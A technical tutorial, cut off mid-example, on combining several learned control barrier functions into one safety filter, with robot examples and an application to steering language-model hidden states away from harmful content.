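# Combining several learned safety constraints into one controller

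## Safety constraints, safe sets and the controller that enforces them

Control theory studies how to choose the inputs of a changing system, such as the throttle and steering of a car, so that the system behaves as its designers want. One part of it deals with safety in the narrow sense of keeping the system's state out of a forbidden region for all time. A common tool for this is the control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state that is positive where the system is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. The CBF comes with a limit on how fast its value may fall.

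Most CBF methods assume that someone can specify the barrier function in advance, for example from the known shape of an obstacle or the width of a lane. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is often unrealistic for a system as complicated as a language model. The function then has to be learned from data, as a classifier that separates safe examples from unsafe ones. A system subject to several rules may have several such classifiers, perhaps trained separately, and one controller that must satisfy them all at once.

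### Two systems with several constraints

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a room with several round pillars. Its state $x$ is its position on the floor, and its input $u$ is its velocity. For a pillar with centre $c_k$ and radius $r_k$ (the robot's own radius included), a suitable function is $b_k(x) = \|x - c_k\|^2 - r_k^2$, which is positive when the robot is clear of the pillar and zero on contact. Each pillar has its own function, and the robot is safe only while none of them is negative. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) gives this case, a cluttered environment with one CBF per obstacle, as an example of where several CBFs are needed.

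A single task can also require several constraints. The tutorial *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation of a two-legged robot that must land each foot on a stepping stone. One barrier function keeps the swinging foot inside a large circle, and another keeps it outside a smaller circle. The region between the circles meets the ground only at the stone.

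The second system is a language model, which generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, every layer of the network has a vector of activations called the hidden state. Tran and colleagues treat that vector as the state $x$. They train small neural networks to tell the hidden states of safe responses from those of harmful ones, and use each network's score as a barrier function. In one experiment they train fourteen barriers, each on one risk category from WildGuardMix, a data set of harmful prompts, and steer the model with all fourteen together.

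An earlier method, the Safety Polytope (SaP) from *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025), uses the same logic with flat boundaries. In the notation of *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a feature vector $z$ computed from the hidden state counts as safe if and only if it satisfies $K$ linear inequalities $\varphi_k^\top z \le \xi_k$. Each inequality defines a barrier function $b_k(z) = \xi_k - \varphi_k^\top z$.

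The robot's equations of motion come from physics, and a pillar is a solid object that anyone can measure, whereas the language model's equations of motion are an approximation and its barrier value is a classifier's estimate. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. They also acknowledge that it covers hidden states and does not strictly guarantee worst-case behavior in the generated text.

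### The dynamics and the barrier condition

The standard model of the system is control-affine:

$$x' = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Here $x'$ is the rate of change of the state. The drift $f(x)$ is that rate when the input is zero, and the matrix $g(x)$ determines how the input moves the state. "Affine" means that the input enters only through multiplication by $g(x)$, never squared or inside a sine, although $f$ and $g$ can be nonlinear in $x$. The robot's input is its velocity, so $f$ is zero, $g$ is the identity matrix, and the model is $x' = u$.

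Tran and colleagues use $x' = u$ for hidden states too. They treat the difference between the hidden states at two successive tokens as the velocity without control, which the controller can replace. They argue that the approximation only has to hold for one step around the current hidden state, because the method re-evaluates the barriers at every token.

A barrier function $b$ picks out a safe set $C = \{x : b(x) \ge 0\}$. By the chain rule, its value along a trajectory changes at the rate

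$$b' = \underbrace{\nabla b(x)^\top f(x)}_{L_f b(x)} + \underbrace{\nabla b(x)^\top g(x)}_{L_g b(x)}\,u .$$

The abbreviations $L_f b$ and $L_g b$ (Lie derivatives) separate the part due to the drift from the part that the input can influence. The CBF condition puts a floor under this rate:

$$b' \ge -\alpha\, b(x), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

and $b$ is a control barrier function if at every relevant state some allowed input satisfies the inequality. The condition in this form goes back to Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, and a preceding conference paper. They allow any strictly increasing function of $b$ that passes through zero in place of $\alpha b$. The linear version is simpler, and it is the one in *BarrierSteer*.

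For example, suppose $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The barrier value may then fall by at most 3 per second where $b = 3$, by at most 0.3 per second where $b = 0.3$, and not at all at the edge of the safe set, where $b = 0$. If the state is outside the set, at $b = -1$, the value must rise by at least 1 per second.

Older work used the simpler requirement $b' \ge 0$ everywhere. This is safe but, as Ames and colleagues point out, too restrictive in the interior of the safe set. A robot that once stood two metres from a pillar could never again come closer than two metres, even though one metre would be safe.

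A larger decay rate $\alpha$ loosens the constraint inside the safe set, where the state may approach the boundary faster, and tightens it outside, where the controller must push the state back harder. Tran and colleagues are referring to the effect outside the set when they describe $\alpha$ as "steering strength".

If the input is an acceleration and the barrier depends only on position, then $L_g b$ is zero, so the input does not appear in $b'$ and no choice of $u$ can affect the inequality. The barrier then has relative degree two, meaning that the input first appears in its second derivative. This matters for most real robots. The tutorial by Ames and colleagues handles it by building a second function, $\nu(x) = b' + p\,b$ with $p > 0$, and imposing the barrier condition on $\nu$. As long as $\nu$ stays non-negative, $b' \ge -p\,b$ holds, which is the original condition. The robot must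 also start with $\nu \ge 0$, so starting clear of the pillar is no longer enough if the robot is moving towards it too fast.

### Why the state stays in the safe set

A set is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in it stays in it. Mitio Nagumo worked out the basic conditions for this in a 1942 German-language paper, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. A trajectory can leave a closed set only by crossing its boundary, so it stays inside if the velocity at every boundary point points inward or along the boundary. For a safe set with a smooth barrier function, this means $b' \ge 0$ wherever $b = 0$. The CBF condition guarantees this because its lower bound on $b'$, $-\alpha b$, is zero on the boundary.

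This argument has two technical requirements, and both can fail in practice. First, the gradient of $b$ must not vanish on the boundary. Suppose a state moves right along a line at constant speed, $x' = 1$, and $b(x) = -x^3$, so the safe set is $x \le 0$. At the edge $b' = -3x^2 = 0$, so the boundary test passes, but the state still leaves the set. Second, the dynamics must not change too abruptly from one state to the next (the usual condition is local Lipschitz continuity). With $x' = \sqrt{|x|}$, the velocity at $x = 0$ is zero, yet $x(t) = t^2/4$ is a solution that starts at zero and leaves the set. Nagumo's first theorem therefore guarantees only that *some* solution remains in the set for a while. He needed an extra bound on how much $f$ varies near the set to show that every solution remains. This is why theorems about safe controllers require the controller to be Lipschitz continuous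 in the state.

The boundary test gives a yes or no. A second argument also gives a number. Suppose that the CBF condition holds along a trajectory, and write $b(t)$ for the barrier value at time $t$. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} b(t)\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(b'(t) + \alpha b(t)\right) \ge 0,$$

so $e^{\alpha t} b(t)$ never decreases, and therefore

$$b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

The comparison argument shows that a barrier value that starts positive stays positive. The value stays above the solution of $y' = -\alpha y$ with the same start, and that solution stays positive. Nagumo's paper already contains a general theorem of this kind, which compares a system of equations with a single scalar equation. The CBF condition also rules out the example with $b = -x^3$, because that example violates it just inside the edge of the safe set, before the state reaches the edge.

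The same bound applies when the system starts outside the safe set. If $b(0)$ is negative, the violation must shrink at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$. Ames and colleagues stress that this is useful in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set, and the controller then drives it back. But the bound guarantees only that the system approaches the safe set, not that it gets there by any particular time, and for small $\alpha$ the approach can be slow. In their main comparison, Tran and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.01$ and count one unit of time per token, so a violation could still be about 37% of its original size after a hundred tokens and satisfy the bound. The model may well return to safety sooner, but the bound does not guarantee it.

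### The safety filter

A robot usually has a controller already, one that drives it towards its goal and knows nothing of pillars. Its proposal is the nominal input, $u_{\text{nom}}$. A safety filter changes the proposal as little as possible so that the barrier condition holds:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)\,u \ge -\alpha\, b(x).$$

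This is a quadratic program (QP) because it minimises a squared distance under linear inequalities. Each inequality is linear in $u$ because the dynamics are control-affine. This holds even when $b$ is a deep neural network, since only the network's value and gradient at the given state enter the inequality.

With one constraint and no limits on the input, the QP has an explicit solution, which Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, write as follows. First compute the shortfall

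$$\eta = -L_f b(x) - L_g b(x)\,u_{\text{nom}} - \alpha\, b(x),$$

the amount by which the nominal input misses the required rate. Then

$$u^* = u_{\text{nom}} + \max(0, \eta)\,\frac{L_g b(x)^\top}{\|L_g b(x)\|^2}$$

whenever $L_g b(x)$ is not zero. If the nominal input already satisfies the condition, $\eta$ is zero or negative and the filter leaves the input alone. Otherwise the acceptable inputs form a half-space that excludes the proposal, and the formula moves the proposal perpendicularly to the nearest point of the half-space.

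Suppose the robot has dynamics $x' = u$ and there is a pillar of radius 1 at the origin, with $b(x) = \|x\|^2 - 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The robot is at $(-2, 0)$ and its goal is beyond the pillar, so the nominal input $(2, 0.5)$ points mostly toward the pillar.

- The barrier value is $4 - 1 = 3$ and the gradient is $2x = (-4, 0)$.
- Under the nominal input $b$ would change at the rate $(-4)(2) + (0)(0.5) = -8$. The condition allows no less than $-3$.
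- The shortfall is $\eta = 8 - 3 = 5$.
- The correction is $5 \cdot (-4, 0)/16 = (-1.25, 0)$, and the filtered input is $(0.75, 0.5)$.

The robot approaches the pillar more slowly and keeps all of its sideways motion. The rate of change of $b$ is now $(-4)(0.75) = -3$, which equals the limit.

If a digital controller holds this input for a tenth of a second, the robot arrives at $(-1.925, 0.05)$ with a barrier value of about 2.708, slightly below the comparison bound of $3e^{-0.1} \approx 2.715$. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the controller corrects its input continuously. The gap is harmless here, but it widens with longer steps, and a language model takes one discrete step per token.

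The example also shows that two barrier functions with the same safe set can produce different behaviour. If the designer had chosen plain distance, $b(x) = \|x\| - 1$, the filtered input at the same point would have been $(1, 0.5)$. The filter uses the size and slope of $b$ as well as its sign, but a classifier can sort every example correctly with almost any sizes and slopes. This is one reason learned constraints need preparation before they are combined.

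Flat spots in the barrier also cause problems. Under $x' = u$ the drift term is zero, so where the gradient vanishes the condition reduces to $0 \ge -\alpha b$, which holds inside the safe set and fails outside it, whatever the input. At the centre of the pillar, for example, $b = -1$ and no direction is better than another, so no input satisfies the condition. Where the gradient is small but nonzero, the formula gives a correction of length $\eta / \|L_g b\|$, which can become very large. A hand-written barrier has flat spots in known places, but a trained network may have them anywhere, including the region of harmful hidden states where the filter is most needed.

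With several constraints the QP keeps its objective and gains one inequality per barrier:

$$L_f b_k(x) + L_g b_k(x)\,u \ge -\alpha\, b_k(x), \qquad k = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each inequality restricts the input to a half-space, and the filter looks for the point nearest to $u_{\text{nom}}$ in the intersection of these half-spaces. An explicit solution still exists for two constraints. With more than two, designers generally either run a numerical solver at every step or first merge the barriers into one function, for instance with a smooth minimum, so that the one-constraint formula applies again.

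### Three sets that must not be empty

Enforcing several constraints together means intersecting sets, and the intersection can be empty. The word "feasible" can refer to any of three sets. $U$ denotes the set of inputs that the system can physically produce.

$$C_{\text{all}} = \{x : b_k(x) \ge 0 \text{ for all } k\}$$

$$U_{\text{all}}(x) = \{u \in U : L_f b_k(x) + L_g b_k(x)\,u \ge -\alpha\, b_k(x) \text{ for all } k\}$$

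$$V = \{x \in C_{\text{all}} : \text{some input signal keeps the system in } C_{\text{all}} \text{ for ever}\}$$

The joint safe set $C_{\text{all}}$ is a set of states. If it is empty, no state satisfies all the rules and no controller can help. Somebody would notice this with hand-drawn obstacles, but nobody can visually inspect fourteen classifiers on a space of very many dimensions, and together they may classify every hidden state as unsafe. Some papers on combining barriers don't address this possibility. Molnar and Ames, for example, assume that the combined safe set is non-empty.

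The set of inputs $U_{\text{all}}(x)$ depends on the state $x$. If it is non-empty, the constraints are compatible at $x$ and the QP has a solution. Otherwise the filter cannot return an input, even though $x$ may satisfy every constraint comfortably. Breeden and Panagou construct a case in which a point mass heads into the corner between two walls. One acceleration satisfies the first wall's condition and another satisfies the second's, but no acceleration within the limits satisfies both.

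$V$, also called the viability kernel, is the part of the joint safe set $C_{\text{all}}$ in which the system can be kept for all time. It can be much smaller than $C_{\text{all}}$, and the two can differ even with a single constraint. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 10 metres away, with brakes that manage 8 metres per second squared, needs $20^2/(2 \cdot 8) = 25$ metres to stop. Its state is in the safe set defined by the rule "distance at least zero" because it has not hit anything yet, but no control input can prevent a collision. With one constraint, the solution is a better barrier function. Ames and colleagues describe how to construct one from a known evasive manoeuvre, here full braking, by setting $b(x)$ to the lowest value that the original constraint function would reach during it. For the car this gives $b = 10 - 25 = -15$, which correctly places the state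 outside the safe set.

That repair works on one constraint at a time. Even if each barrier alone has a large safe set, an acceptable input at every state and a proof of forward invariance, any of the three sets can still be empty when the barriers are combined.

If $V$ is non-empty, so is $C_{\text{all}}$, because $V$ lies inside it. If $U_{\text{all}}(x)$ is non-empty at every state of the joint safe set, and a sufficiently regular controller always picks its input from $U_{\text{all}}(x)$, then the joint safe set is forward invariant and $V$ equals $C_{\text{all}}$. Compatibility at one state, or at every state visited in a test, is not enough to establish this. If $U_{\text{all}}(x)$ is empty at a few states, $V$ may still be non-empty. The inequalities depend on $\alpha$, so a different decay rate may allow a common input, and even where none exists, the system may be able to stay within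 a smaller region of $C_{\text{all}}$ indefinitely.

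## Preparing learned constraints before they are combined

A learned barrier function may reach the designer as a trained network with a short description, which is not enough to combine it with others. The designer also has to find out which sign means safe, how large the values typically are, and how often the function misclassifies new states. Other necessary details are the system and input limits used to generate the training data, and whether training enforced the CBF condition or only fit the safe and unsafe labels. The training method determines most of the answers.

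### Training on labelled states

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, set out a loss function that later methods reuse with small changes. It needs safe states, unsafe states, and pairs $(x_i, u_i)$ of a safe state and the input that an expert chose there. With $[z]_+ = \max(z, 0)$, the loss is

$$w_s \sum_{\text{safe}} [m_s - b(x_i)]_+ \;+\; w_u \sum_{\text{unsafe}} [m_u + b(x_j)]_+ \;+\; w_d \sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[m_d - b'(x_i, u_i) - \alpha b(x_i)\right]_+$$

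plus a penalty on large network weights. Each bracket is a hinge loss, which is zero once the network meets a requirement with the margin $m$ to spare and otherwise grows with the shortfall. The sums over safe and unsafe states put the right sign on the labelled examples. The sum over pairs enforces the CBF condition. That condition asks only for one acceptable input per state, so the expert's input can serve as the proof that one exists.

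The loss is evaluated at only finitely many states, so Robey and colleagues use a bound on the slope of $b$ to cover the states in between. Suppose that $b$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that every state in the unsafe region has a sample within distance $\epsilon$. If $b \le -m_u$ at every sample, then $b \le -m_u + L\epsilon$ in the whole region, which is negative when $\epsilon < m_u / L$. With $L = 5$ and $m_u = 0.3$, every unsafe state needs a sample closer than 0.06. The same argument applied to $b' + \alpha b$ extends the CBF condition from the samples to the states between them.

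Robey and colleagues verified these conditions on a problem with two state variables. But the number of samples needed grows like $(r/\epsilon)^d$ for a region of diameter $r$ in $d$ dimensions. With $r/\epsilon = 10$, two dimensions require about a hundred samples, and a hidden state with a thousand dimensions requires about $10^{1000}$, so a comparable proof is infeasible for language models.

Their method does not need examples of failure. It labels a thin layer of states around the demonstrated region as unsafe, which keeps the learned safe set inside the region the expert visited. "Unsafe" then partly means "unfamiliar". If several barriers come from different sets of demonstrations, their joint safe set can contain only the states that are familiar in every set, which may be very few.

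### A classifier is not yet a control barrier function

Without the sum over pairs, the result is a classifier of states, and nothing in its training ensures that some allowed input satisfies the CBF condition. Robey and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier method that fitted a support vector machine, a standard kind of classifier, to safe and unsafe states.

How much this matters depends on the input limits. Under $x' = u$ with unlimited $u$, any function whose gradient never vanishes is a CBF, since a large enough input can always raise its value. Tran and colleagues, who train several barriers jointly on hidden states, use this model. When inputs are limited, as with a car's brakes, a nonvanishing gradient does not guarantee that a function is a CBF.

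A classifier can also have the wrong shape even if all its signs are right. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, study robots that act on camera images through a world model, a network that compresses each image into a vector and predicts how the robot's actions change it. They start from a classifier $\ell$ that is positive on safe vectors and compute from it a value function

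$$V(x) = \min\left\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V(x^+)\right\},$$

where $x^+$ is the next state after input $u$. $V(x)$ is the lowest value that $\ell$ will ever reach if the robot always picks the best input. In theory this turns the classifier into a CBF, because $V$ is non-negative exactly where the robot can stay safe. In practice a trained classifier puts most states near its highest or lowest output, with a cliff between the two. $V$ then has the same plateaus, and the filter rates almost all inputs as equally safe until the robot is nearly in trouble.

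Their remedy is a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that pulls the slope of $\ell$ towards a fixed value at points between safe and failed examples and needs no new labels. For a simulated car, the penalty cut the largest jump of $\ell$ in a single time step about sevenfold, from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, while the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, barely changed (0.981 without the penalty, 0.991 with it).

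The difference appeared when a robot arm had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling. Over 60 trials per method, the unfiltered controller spilled in 62% and succeeded in 38%. The CBF-style filter built on the steep classifier prevented every spill but still succeeded in only 38%, because the arm stalled instead. With the smooth classifier, the filter also prevented every spill and succeeded in 80%. Nakamura and colleagues also prove that the slope of $V$ is at most a constant times the slope of $\ell$, as long as the dynamics do not drive neighbouring states apart too quickly. Under that condition, a smooth classifier is enough to make $V$ smooth, but the evidence that a steep one does harm is experimental.

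### Inferring a constraint from demonstrations

Sometimes nobody can label the failures. For example, good drivers avoid tailgating, but few could say at which distance and speed it begins. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) infers the rule from what an expert avoids. It compares the expert's trajectories with those of a controller that pursues the same goal without the rule, and looks for states that only the controller visits. It then runs the controller under the inferred constraint, compares the trajectories again, and repeats until the two sets look alike.

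*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses ICL to produce labels and then trains a barrier on them. The constraint network $\hat c$ learns to output $+1$ on states the controller visits and $-1$ on states from the demonstrations. The paper labels new simulated states as unsafe where $\hat c \ge \delta$, for a threshold $\delta$, and trains the barrier with the two label terms and the CBF term described above. For comparison, it also trains a barrier on simulated states with the true labels. The table gives the percentages of runs that ended in a collision and at the goal.

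| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, round obstacle | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8 | 0.3 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Planar quadrotor | 17.1 | 1.5 | 77.2 | 98.0 |

Yang and Sibai's description of the two as comparable fits the first three rows but hardly fits the quadrotor, which has the most state variables (six). Part of the gap on the quadrotor comes from searching a coarse grid of inputs to save training time. Without this shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and success rose to 87.6%.

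They also tested a method from *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (Lindemann, Robey and colleagues, 2021) that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. It avoided all collisions in the point-robot task but reached the goal in only 9.8% of runs, because it had marked part of the demonstrated region as unsafe. On the quadrotor, it collided in 75% of runs and never reached the goal.

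### Learned constraints as reachable tubes

An expert driver avoids collisions and every state from which a collision is unavoidable. Demonstrations therefore contain neither kind of state, so a learner cannot use them to distinguish the two. The states from which failure is inevitable form the backward reachable tube of the failure set. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that inverse constraint learning (ICL) recovers this tube rather than the failure set itself. The proof assumes an exact solver and demonstrations that cover every state outside the tube.

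The result was checked on a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations each for an agile version and a sluggish one. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, the sluggish one by up to 0.7. Although the obstacle was the same, the constraint learned from the sluggish car covered a visibly larger region. Both learned regions resembled the tubes that a numerical solver computed.

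This partly helps with a single constraint, because the complement of the tube is the viability kernel from the previous section, which is the set a CBF should describe. But the kernel is the one for the demonstrator's system.

The speeding car from the previous section can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the demonstrator's car braked at 4, the learned constraint begins 50 metres from the wall and keeps our car farther away than necessary. If the demonstrator's car braked at 16, the constraint begins at 12.5 metres, so it classifies our car as safe at 20 metres, where it is already too close to stop before hitting the wall.

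Qadri and colleagues are less worried about a constraint that comes from a more agile system, because they consider controllers optimised over whole trajectories, which account for their own stopping distance. A safety filter that checks one step at a time doesn't, so for a filter this is the dangerous case. When the constraint comes from a less agile system, they find that the new controller is too cautious. The caution compounds because the controller must avoid both the borrowed tube and every state from which its own system would inevitably enter that tube. Sometimes no controller can satisfy the borrowed constraint.

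Combining constraints makes this worse because constraints learned from different demonstrators describe different machines, and the overlap of their safe sets may not be viable for either machine. Even when all the constraints describe the same robot, it may be able to avoid each of two obstacles separately but not both, so tubes learned one obstacle at a time leave out the states from which it cannot avoid both. Demonstrations by an expert who followed all the rules at once would rule out those states, but they yield a single joint constraint rather than several reusable ones.

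A learned constraint should therefore be stored with the dynamics and input limits. An early method, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), takes both as known inputs to the inference.

### A common sign and a common scale

Some learned constraints need their sign flipped. Yang and Sibai's $\hat c$ is high on unsafe states, so the matching barrier is $b = \delta - \hat c$. Sign mistakes are easy to make and produce no error message. For example, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from several systems and taking the *minimum*, which keeps a state as unsafe only if every learned constraint marks it as unsafe. Their functions are also high on unsafe states, so for barriers in the convention used here the same operation is a maximum. A minimum would instead mark a state as unsafe if any of the constraints did.

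The barriers also need a common scale. Suppose one network's outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$ and another's between $-500$ and $500$. The joint safe set depends only on the signs of these outputs, but inside it the smallest value will nearly always come from the first network, even where the state is much closer to breaking the second rule.

Molnar and Ames suggest passing each barrier through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes its values between $-1$ and $1$. Since $\tanh$ is increasing and $\tanh(0) = 0$, the safe set stays the same.

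The rescaling flattens the barrier where its values are large, which recreates the plateaus that Nakamura and colleagues worked to remove. Dividing by a typical value $s$ first, as in $\tanh(b/s)$, keeps most states on the steep part of the curve. The rescaling also changes the meaning of the decay rate $\alpha$, so the designer should choose $\alpha$ after rescaling. At $b = 3$ and $s = 1$, the slope of $\tanh$ is about 0.0099, so the rescaled condition with the same $\alpha$ lets the original barrier fall at up to about $101\alpha$, compared with $3\alpha$ under the original condition. At $b = -3$, it requires the barrier to rise at about $101\alpha$ or faster, instead of $3\alpha$.

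### A margin for error

Let $b_k$ be the correct barriers and $\hat b_k$ the learned ones, and suppose that $|\hat b_k(x) - b_k(x)| \le e$ for every $k$. Merging does not make this error larger. Every $\hat b_k$ is at most $b_k + e$, so the smallest $\hat b_k$ is at most the smallest $b_k$ plus $e$, and the same argument works downwards. For the smooth minimum

$$B = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\kappa b_k},$$

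raising every $b_k$ by $e$ raises $B$ by exactly $e$, and $B$ never falls when one of the $b_k$ rises. So $\hat B$ also lies within $e$ of $B$, however many barriers there are. If the controller treats only states with $\hat B \ge e$ as safe, the correct $B$ is non-negative at all of them.

Setting a margin from the error in a learned constraint's value requires a correct value to compare it with, such as a distance or the value function $V$. For a classifier of harmful content, only the sign of the output has a meaning, so the margin must be set from counts of misclassified examples.

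The CBF condition needs more, because it contains the gradient. A small error in value allows a large error in slope: $0.01 \sin(1000x)$ never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. If the true slope is 1, the learned slope can then be anything from $-9$ to $11$, and the filter may push the state the wrong way. Suppose that the gradient of $\hat b$ is wrong by at most $e_g$ and that the state moves at a speed of at most $M$. Then

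$$b' + \alpha b \ \ge\ \hat b' + \alpha \hat b - \alpha e - e_g M,$$

so the filter has to enforce $\hat b' \ge -\alpha \hat b + \alpha e + e_g M$.

Merging can increase the gradient error even though it cannot increase the value error. The gradient of the smooth minimum is an average of the individual gradients, weighted according to the barrier values. Errors of size $e$ in these values can change a weight by a factor of up to $\exp(2\kappa e)$, which is about 7.4 for $\kappa = 10$ and $e = 0.1$. If two barriers are almost tied and their gradients point in opposite directions, a small value error can determine which gradient the filter follows.

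### Thresholds and conformal guarantees

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from held-out examples without assuming anything about how the network works. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to filters that accept or refuse a robot's proposed action. With the sign convention used here, the designer collects $n$ unsafe examples not used in training and sorts their barrier values from highest to lowest. To let through at most a share $\delta$ of unsafe cases, the designer takes the value at position $\delta(n+1)$, rounded down, and accepts only cases with a higher barrier value. With 99 unsafe examples and $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is the fifth-highest value. Subtracting this value from the barrier moves the threshold back to zero.

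The guarantee requires that new unsafe cases be exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means roughly that both come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. Running the filter makes this less likely to hold, because it changes which states the system visits. The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so the error rate for a particular threshold can exceed $\delta$.

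With a poor network, the filter keeps the same guarantee as with a good one but refuses more safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measure part of this effect by dividing the network's internal states and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with an unsafe one. They compared three ways of bringing safety labels into the system in a visual navigation task. With a separate encoder trained only on the labels, safe and unsafe actions shared cells least often, and the filter refused the fewest safe actions.

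False alarms accumulate when several constraints are combined. Suppose each of 14 barriers wrongly rejects 1% of safe states. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one barrier rejects a safe state is $1 - 0.99^{14} \approx 13.1\%$. Without independence, the chance can range from 1%, if the false alarms always coincide, to 14%, if no two do. Missed violations do not accumulate in this way, because a state that breaks rule $k$ gets through only if all 14 barriers accept it. The chance of accepting it is therefore no higher than barrier $k$'s own miss rate.

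Guaranteeing all the error margins at once requires more confidence in each one. Suppose the designer wants 95% confidence that all 14 margins hold together. If each margin holds with 95% confidence, the probability that they all hold is 49% if they are independent, and could be as low as 30% if they are not. The union bound, which adds up the individual risks, allows each barrier a risk of $5\%/14 \approx 0.36\%$, or about 99.64% confidence. For conformal thresholds, this raises the smallest usable number of held-out examples from 19 to 279 per barrier. The theorem that Mootz and colleagues use holds for any score fixed in advance, so a designer who only needs to limit missed violations can merge the barriers first and calibrate the merged barrier once, on examples that break at least one rule.

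These thresholds correct values but not gradients. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) shifts a learned barrier down by a conformal error bound and notes that this does not change the gradients. The shift therefore covers the $\alpha e$ term in the inequality above but not the $e_g M$ term.

*CPED-NCBFs* (MS, Dsouza and Prakash, 2025) calibrates the CBF condition directly. It computes separate margins for safe states, unsafe states and the CBF condition, allots a third of the permitted risk to each, and then retrains the network with these margins in the loss. On a simulated vehicle trained with 1,000 samples, 98.8% of runs were safe, against 90.5% for a network with fixed margins. With 10,000 samples, the fixed margins did slightly better (99.7% against 99.4%), so the method helps mainly when data are scarce. Because retraining changes the function the margins were computed for, the final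 network needs a fresh calibration set.

Other recent work tries to make conformal filters less cautious. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) separates the filter's errors from rare failures of the runtime inference it depends on. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a pedestrian, this certified a more permissive filter than standard conformal prediction. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adjusts the threshold during operation, based on the difference between the predicted safety value and the value after the next observation. It guarantees only the long-run average rate of actions that the learned value function rates as unsafe, so errors can still cluster in a short period. None of these methods proves that the CBF condition holds at every state. That requires formal verification, as in *Scalable Verification of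 Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

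## Choosing a rule for merging the constraints

Once the barriers use the same sign convention and scale, the designer specifies which combinations of rules count as safe, then picks a method to enforce them. This order matters because some methods can only require all the rules to hold, while others allow alternatives but give up exactness or smoothness.

### Writing the specification in AND, OR and NOT

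Each logical word corresponds to an operation on barrier values:

- Rule 1 AND rule 2: $\min(b_1, b_2) \ge 0$.
- Rule 1 OR rule 2: $\max(b_1, b_2) \ge 0$.
- NOT rule 1: $-b_1 \ge 0$.

*Multi-objective Compositions for Collision-Free Connectivity Maintenance in Teams of Mobile Robots* (2016) was an early attempt to combine barriers into a single function using AND and OR. *Nonsmooth Barrier Functions with Applications to Multi-Robot Systems* (2017) used the minimum and maximum to combine them.

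A team of leader and follower robots needs AND, OR and NOT. In *Boolean Composability of Constraints and Control Synthesis for Multi-Robot Systems* (Glotfelter, Cortés and Egerstedt), every pair of robots must stay a minimum distance apart AND every robot must avoid the obstacles AND each follower must stay close to leader 1 OR leader 2. "Close" is the NOT of "far apart", so the distance function used to prevent collisions can also keep followers near a leader, with its sign flipped and a different threshold.

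AND, OR and NOT can be nested to any depth. *A Control Barrier Function Composition Approach for Multi-Agent Systems in Marine Applications* (2024) gives the example "((1 AND 2) OR 3) OR NOT 4". If constraints 1 to 4 have barrier values of 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the AND gives −0.2, the first OR raises this to 0.1, and the last OR compares 0.1 with −0.3. The result is 0.1, so the state counts as safe even though it violates constraint 2.

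With learned barriers, OR and NOT need more care than AND. An OR accepts a state that violates every constraint if any one classifier wrongly labels it safe, so missed violations accumulate in an OR as false alarms do in an AND. Negating a conservative classifier makes it permissive. If training labelled unfamiliar states as unsafe, the negated barrier rates all of them as safe. The designer should therefore negate the barrier before subtracting the error margin.

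### The exact minimum and maximum

The hard minimum $B = \min_k b_k$ describes the joint safe set exactly, but its gradient is undefined wherever two barriers tie for the lowest value. The usual CBF condition requires this gradient, so it can't be applied at those points.

Ties may look too rare to matter, but the filter can steer the state straight into them. Consider a robot with $x' = u$ in a corridor with a left wall at $x_1 = 0$, a right wall at $x_1 = 1.1$ and a floor at $x_2 = 0$:

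$$b_1 = x_1, \qquad b_2 = 1.1 - x_1, \qquad b_3 = x_2.$$

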